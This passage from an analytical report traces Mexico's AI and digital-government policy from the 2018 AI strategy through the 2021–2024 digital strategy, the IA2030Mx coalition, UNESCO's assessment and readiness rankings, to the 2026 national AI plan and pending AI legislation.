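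The objection is that five actions without money, deadlines or legal force were only a start on a strategy. By contrast, Colombia's national council for economic and social policy approved that country's 2019 policy, which included a schedule for tracking both the work and the spending. Mexico's fifth action was to work towards an official national AI policy, so the government treated that policy as still to come.

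García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez lean the same way in their wording. They describe Mexico as the first country in the region to coordinate efforts to launch a strategy, and they classify its texts as strategy "projects". But they did not examine the five actions. For Mexico, they combined the consultants' report with an agenda that the IA2030Mx coalition published in 2020, and found that ethics and human rights featured prominently in both the proposed principles and the planned work. This is good evidence of what Mexican experts and their foreign partners wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the federal government had adopted, because neither text was an official plan.

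Wilson Center commentary describes Mexico as still lacking an AI strategy, and ILIA (2024), a Latin American AI index, reports that the country continues to have no national strategy or policy. Both judgments concern years after 2018, and a government can announce a strategy that its successor drops. They are evidence against Zapata and Gomez-Mont's description of the 2018 strategy as an "official roadmap", but not against the date of the announcement.

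Mexico's claim to be among the first ten countries with an AI strategy is plausible but hard to settle. Canada, Japan and China published strategies in 2017, and the United Kingdom published its main AI plan in April 2018, a month after Mexico's announcement. Few countries were ahead of Mexico, but its exact position depends on how many other short announcements count as strategies. If Mexico's list of five actions counts, similar lists from other governments should too.

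On balance, Mexico was the first government in Latin America to announce an AI strategy, but Colombia has a better claim to the first strategy with a formal policy and a plan to carry it out. Mexico has a stronger claim to being first with its November documents. The OECD credits it with the region's first national AI principles, a year before Uruguay's. By 2022, only these two countries had issued guides for assessing the impact of algorithms in public administration, and Uruguay's dated from 2020.

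## What remained after the change of government, 2018–2026

### New powers for a departing team

The Ministry of Public Administration lost its digital powers through a reform of the Organic Law of the Federal Public Administration, which sets out what each part of the federal government does. The official gazette published the reform on 30 November 2018, Peña Nieto's last day in office. Under the reformed Article 8, the president could define federal policy on information technology and digital government, and the Coordination did this work for him.

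The reform gave the Coordination the formal authority it had lacked for five years, but too late for the people who had written the strategy to use it. Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president the next day and brought in his own team. His coalition had controlled Congress since September, so the reform was probably preparation for his government rather than a late success for the outgoing one.

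### The 2021–2024 strategy

The new team took almost three years to publish its own strategy. Carlos Emiliano Calderón Mercado, head of the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional, signed the *Acuerdo por el que se expide la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2021-2024* (2021) in August 2021. It took effect on 6 September, when the government had about three years left in office.

| | 2013 strategy | 2021–2024 strategy |
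|---|---|---|
| Aims | Better public services, digital economy, education, health, civic innovation | Reform of the government's own technology, and internet coverage for poor and remote areas |
| Structure | Five objectives, five enablers, 62 lines of action | Two axes, nine specific objectives, 42 lines of action |
| Numerical targets | 59.29 on the digitization index by 2018, and a share of people dealing with government online | None |
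| Binding force | Through the Close and Modern Government Programme | Through the agreement that issued it |
| AI | Not covered; federal work began in 2017 | Not covered |

The new strategy's principles were austerity, efficiency, information security, the fight against corruption and "technological sovereignty", by which officials meant the nation's sole right to decide its digital policy. They also wanted technological independence, or freedom from conditions that suppliers imposed arbitrarily. Ministries were to prefer free software, share the code of their applications and buy technology to common standards. Calderón's team wrote that some governments had used the fashion for digitalization as a pretext for wasting public money, and rejected the idea that a procedure counts as digitized merely because it passes through a computer system. That is a fair objection to some of the totals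 for gob.mx, which included information pages and web forms.

The government kept the 2013 plan's goals of extending the fibre backbone, promoting the shared mobile network, encouraging electronic signatures and getting agencies to exchange data. But none of its 42 lines of action dealt with open data, electronic medical records, teacher training or technology for small firms. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an assessment of Mexico's readiness for AI, found that the country had yet to put open data into practice, despite having one of the world's strongest laws on access to information. Public spending on information technology had also fallen markedly.

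The 2021 agreement sets no numerical targets for judging success or failure. This was a step backwards, because the digitization index, despite its faults, had allowed CONEVAL to measure the distance to a goal.

The 2021–2024 strategy does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Its closest reference is to the transparency of code and algorithms, in a list of humanist values. The last of the five actions in the 2018 AI strategy was to promote continuity and work towards an official policy, but this failed within the federal government.

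### The AI subcommission and the impact guide

The fate of the AI subcommission is unclear. It belonged to the interministerial e-government commission, which is not among the Mexican bodies UNESCO lists in its 2024 assessment. UNESCO does list another interministerial commission, for information technology and information security. If this replaced the e-government commission, as seems likely, the AI subcommission lost its parent body.

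The impact guide probably fell out of use without formal repeal. The 2021 agreement cancelled only administrative rules that conflicted with it, and a guide to assessing AI systems hardly conflicted. The OECD's policy database still lists the guide as *Los Principios y Guía de Análisis de Impacto*, but the unit that was supposed to register high-impact systems had already lost its authority.

### The coalition outside government

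The AI work lasted longer outside government. Nine institutions from the public sector, business, universities and civil society founded the IA2030Mx coalition in 2018, and it reportedly grew to more than 110. The coalition organized its work under six themes, listed in OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda*, and most follow the 2018 report closely.

| Theme in the coalition's agenda | Corresponding area of the 2018 report |
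|---|---|
| Data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity | Data infrastructure |
| Ethics | Ethics and regulation |
| Research and development | Research |
| Governance, government and public services | Government and public services |
| Skills, capacities and education | Skills |
| Mexicans abroad | None |

The agenda's stated objectives are, with small changes in wording, the five actions of the government's 2018 AI strategy. They are to develop an inclusive governance framework, identify industry's uses and needs, consult the public on the "Policy Report", support Mexico's leadership abroad and promote continuity between administrations. The third objective refers specifically to the report's medium- and long-term recommendations, which supports the narrower account of what the government had promised to consult on.

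The coalition therefore preserved both the consultants' themes and the government's list. It could not supply what the 2018 documents had lacked, such as the power to direct ministries or a federal budget. The OECD puts annual spending on the agenda at €120,000. The OECD's entry lists the economy ministry and the coalition as responsible for developing the strategy, and "National AI Alliance (ANIA) and other actors" as responsible for implementing it. The coalition's board reports on progress, and its evaluation results are not public.

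The same entry classifies the agenda as an active national AI strategy that began in 2018. A database can count a coalition's plan as national policy even if no government has adopted it, which helps explain why some international comparisons list Mexico as having a strategy and others list it as having none.

### The proposals of 2024

Alejandra Lagunes, one of the main figures of the 2013 strategy as head of the Coordination under Peña Nieto, returned to AI policy as a senator leading the National AI Alliance (ANIA). From June 2023, UNESCO gave the alliance technical help in assessing the state of AI in Mexico and what policies and rules the country needed. More than 250 people and organizations contributed, partly through 18 discussion groups. Centro-i, a Mexican organization, carried out the assessment under Elena Estavillo.

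The resulting report mentions the 2018 work but describes it loosely, as an initiative to draw up a national digital strategy that would take AI into account. The digital strategy was already more than four years old in 2018, and the AI strategy was a separate document. UNESCO says Mexico took an active part in the international debate that year, including by supporting a United Nations resolution on the effects of technological change. According to UNESCO, countries at a similar level of development then made important progress while Mexico moved away from its leading position.

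According to the assessment, Mexico had no national digital plan or strategy, and none for AI. The first claim is literally wrong, because the 2021–2024 strategy was still in force, though the assessors may have regarded it as a policy for the government's own computers and networks rather than a plan for the country. They were right that Mexico had no AI strategy. They cited the 2023 edition of the Latin American AI index, which gave Mexico 8.33 points for strategy, against a regional average of 35.41, and 2.78 for vision and institutions, against an average of 33.68.

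UNESCO recommended that Mexico map the organizations working on AI, bring the relevant law together, design institutions to govern the technology, and issue a national strategy. The government had said in March 2018 that it would work towards such a strategy. UNESCO also expected Mexico to build on two autonomous bodies, the telecommunications regulator and the data protection institute INAI. The 2018 report had recommended that INAI update the privacy rules. A constitutional reform abolished both bodies in December 2024.

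ANIA also proposed an agenda for the next presidential term, which the OECD's database lists as *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. Nobody has evaluated the proposal. The alliance returned to some ideas and partners from 2018. Its working groups called for an AI "sandbox" for trying out systems and rules, and it began a study with the British Embassy to update what was known about AI in Mexico. The embassy had commissioned the 2018 report, in which the consultants had proposed a sandbox for data.

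### Mexico's place in the readiness rankings

Oxford Insights, which co-wrote the 2018 report, also publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments by their capacity to use AI. Mexico's fall from 22nd to 68th place is not a reliable measure of what it lost after 2018, because the two positions are not comparable. The 22nd place most likely dates from the first edition, in 2017, which covered only the 35 countries then in the OECD. Later editions rank most of the world's governments, so a country could drop dozens of places without getting any worse. Oxford Insights has also changed its indicators since then, so the scores are unsuitable for measuring a trend.

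In the 2025 edition Mexico came 77th of 195, as El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reports. Relative to the number of governments ranked, that is a better position than the earlier one:

22 ÷ 35 = 63% of the way down the list

77 ÷ 195 = 39% of the way down the list

This does not show an improvement either, because the first list covered mostly rich countries. Comparisons within a single year are more useful. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, compared Mexico with nine other emerging economies, including Brazil, India, Colombia and Kenya. On the index's measure of policy capacity, which covers a government's vision and commitment, Mexico scored 35 out of 100, the lowest of the ten. Brazil scored 88 and India 96. Mexico also ranked last for resilience and the spread of AI through the economy,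 but it scored higher than Kenya and Nigeria on infrastructure.

However, Mexico came second of the ten, just behind Thailand, on an International Monetary Fund index of how prepared whole economies are for AI. Its weakness therefore seems to lie more in government policy than in general economic conditions. This is consistent with federal AI policy having stopped in 2018, although the ranking cannot show that the stop caused the low score.

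Oxford Insights also has a stake in the subject, because it advised Mexico to build institutions for AI and later scored the government on its vision and commitment. Mexico's low policy score is reasonable evidence that the government did not follow up the 2018 work, but not independent evidence that the advice was good. The 2025 data predate the federal plan of April 2026.

### A new agency and a national plan

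President Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024, moved responsibility for digital government again. The Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones, or ATDT) began work in January 2025 and took over the Coordination's area of responsibility. The OECD describes the agency's main task as putting in-person government procedures online. The agency is also supposed to unify the government's technical capacity, cut costs and increase technological autonomy. The main task resembles the aims of the 2013 strategy, while the other goals are closer to those of the 2021–2024 strategy.

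On 29 January 2026, the agency and the science ministry, Secihti, presented the *Principios de Chapultepec* (Secihti y ATDT, 2026), a declaration on the ethical use and development of AI. The science minister, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, called it a roadmap for public policy in the joint statement *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas* (Secihti y ATDT, 2026). The ten principles require a human to be responsible for every automated public decision and call for transparency about algorithms. They overlap with the 14 principles of 2018, which also dealt with responsibility and the explanation of decisions.

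A National Artificial Intelligence Plan followed in April, although it attracted little public attention until September. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) describes its main projects:

- a supercomputer called Coatlicue, at a cost of about 6 billion pesos
- a public training centre with a first intake of 10,000 students, in alliance with 14 global technology companies
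- an "AI Factory" of 100 specialists who design software for public use
- a $7 million modernization of a government data centre in Aguascalientes

One tool in the plan, Ventanilla 24/7, uses language models to help people find federal procedures by describing what they need in everyday words. It serves the same purpose as the earlier National Single Window, using technology that did not exist in 2013.

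Mexico therefore has a federal AI plan with funding and projects, which the 2018 AI strategy never had. The plan's legal force is less clear. Cuellar (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial*, writes that the agency published it on its official website, a weaker step than the 2021 agreement that bound every federal body. In October, Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) criticized a newly published national strategy, most likely the same plan, for being late and promising more than it scheduled. The column also called it Mexico's first, which is wrong if the March 2018 announcement counts as a strategy but defensible if a strategy needs funded projects.

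### No general AI law

Congress has not passed a general law on AI. In July 2025, a Senate committee published a working document that proposed banning some uses, such as social scoring, and imposing stricter controls on high-risk systems. Congress would first have to amend Articles 3 and 73 of the constitution, then bring 17 existing laws into line. The committee said in April 2026 that it was ready to introduce a bill, but the session ended without one reaching the full Senate, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026).

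Senator Karina Ruiz had introduced a separate bill, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz, 2026), on 11 February. In its explanatory text, she argued that a national strategy was urgent both for competitiveness and for protecting rights. The bill would create a national AI agency to classify systems and set criteria for assessing their impact, and would allow fines. Those powers would give impact assessment the legal backing that the 2018 guide lacked, but the bill was still in committee in July. The federal rules already in force apply to particular activities, such as cloning performers' voices and using algorithms to manage platform workers.

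On 3 December 2026 Sheinbaum said that Mexico could not be left behind in regulating AI and that experts and legislators would discuss how to do it. She wanted to avoid mistakes in the rules without leaving the country vulnerable (Castillo Vázquez, 2026, *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*). The discussions are planned for 2027 (El Imparcial, 2026, *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027*). *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (Zócalo, 2026) presented this as a postponement, since the president had raised the need for regulation earlier in the year.
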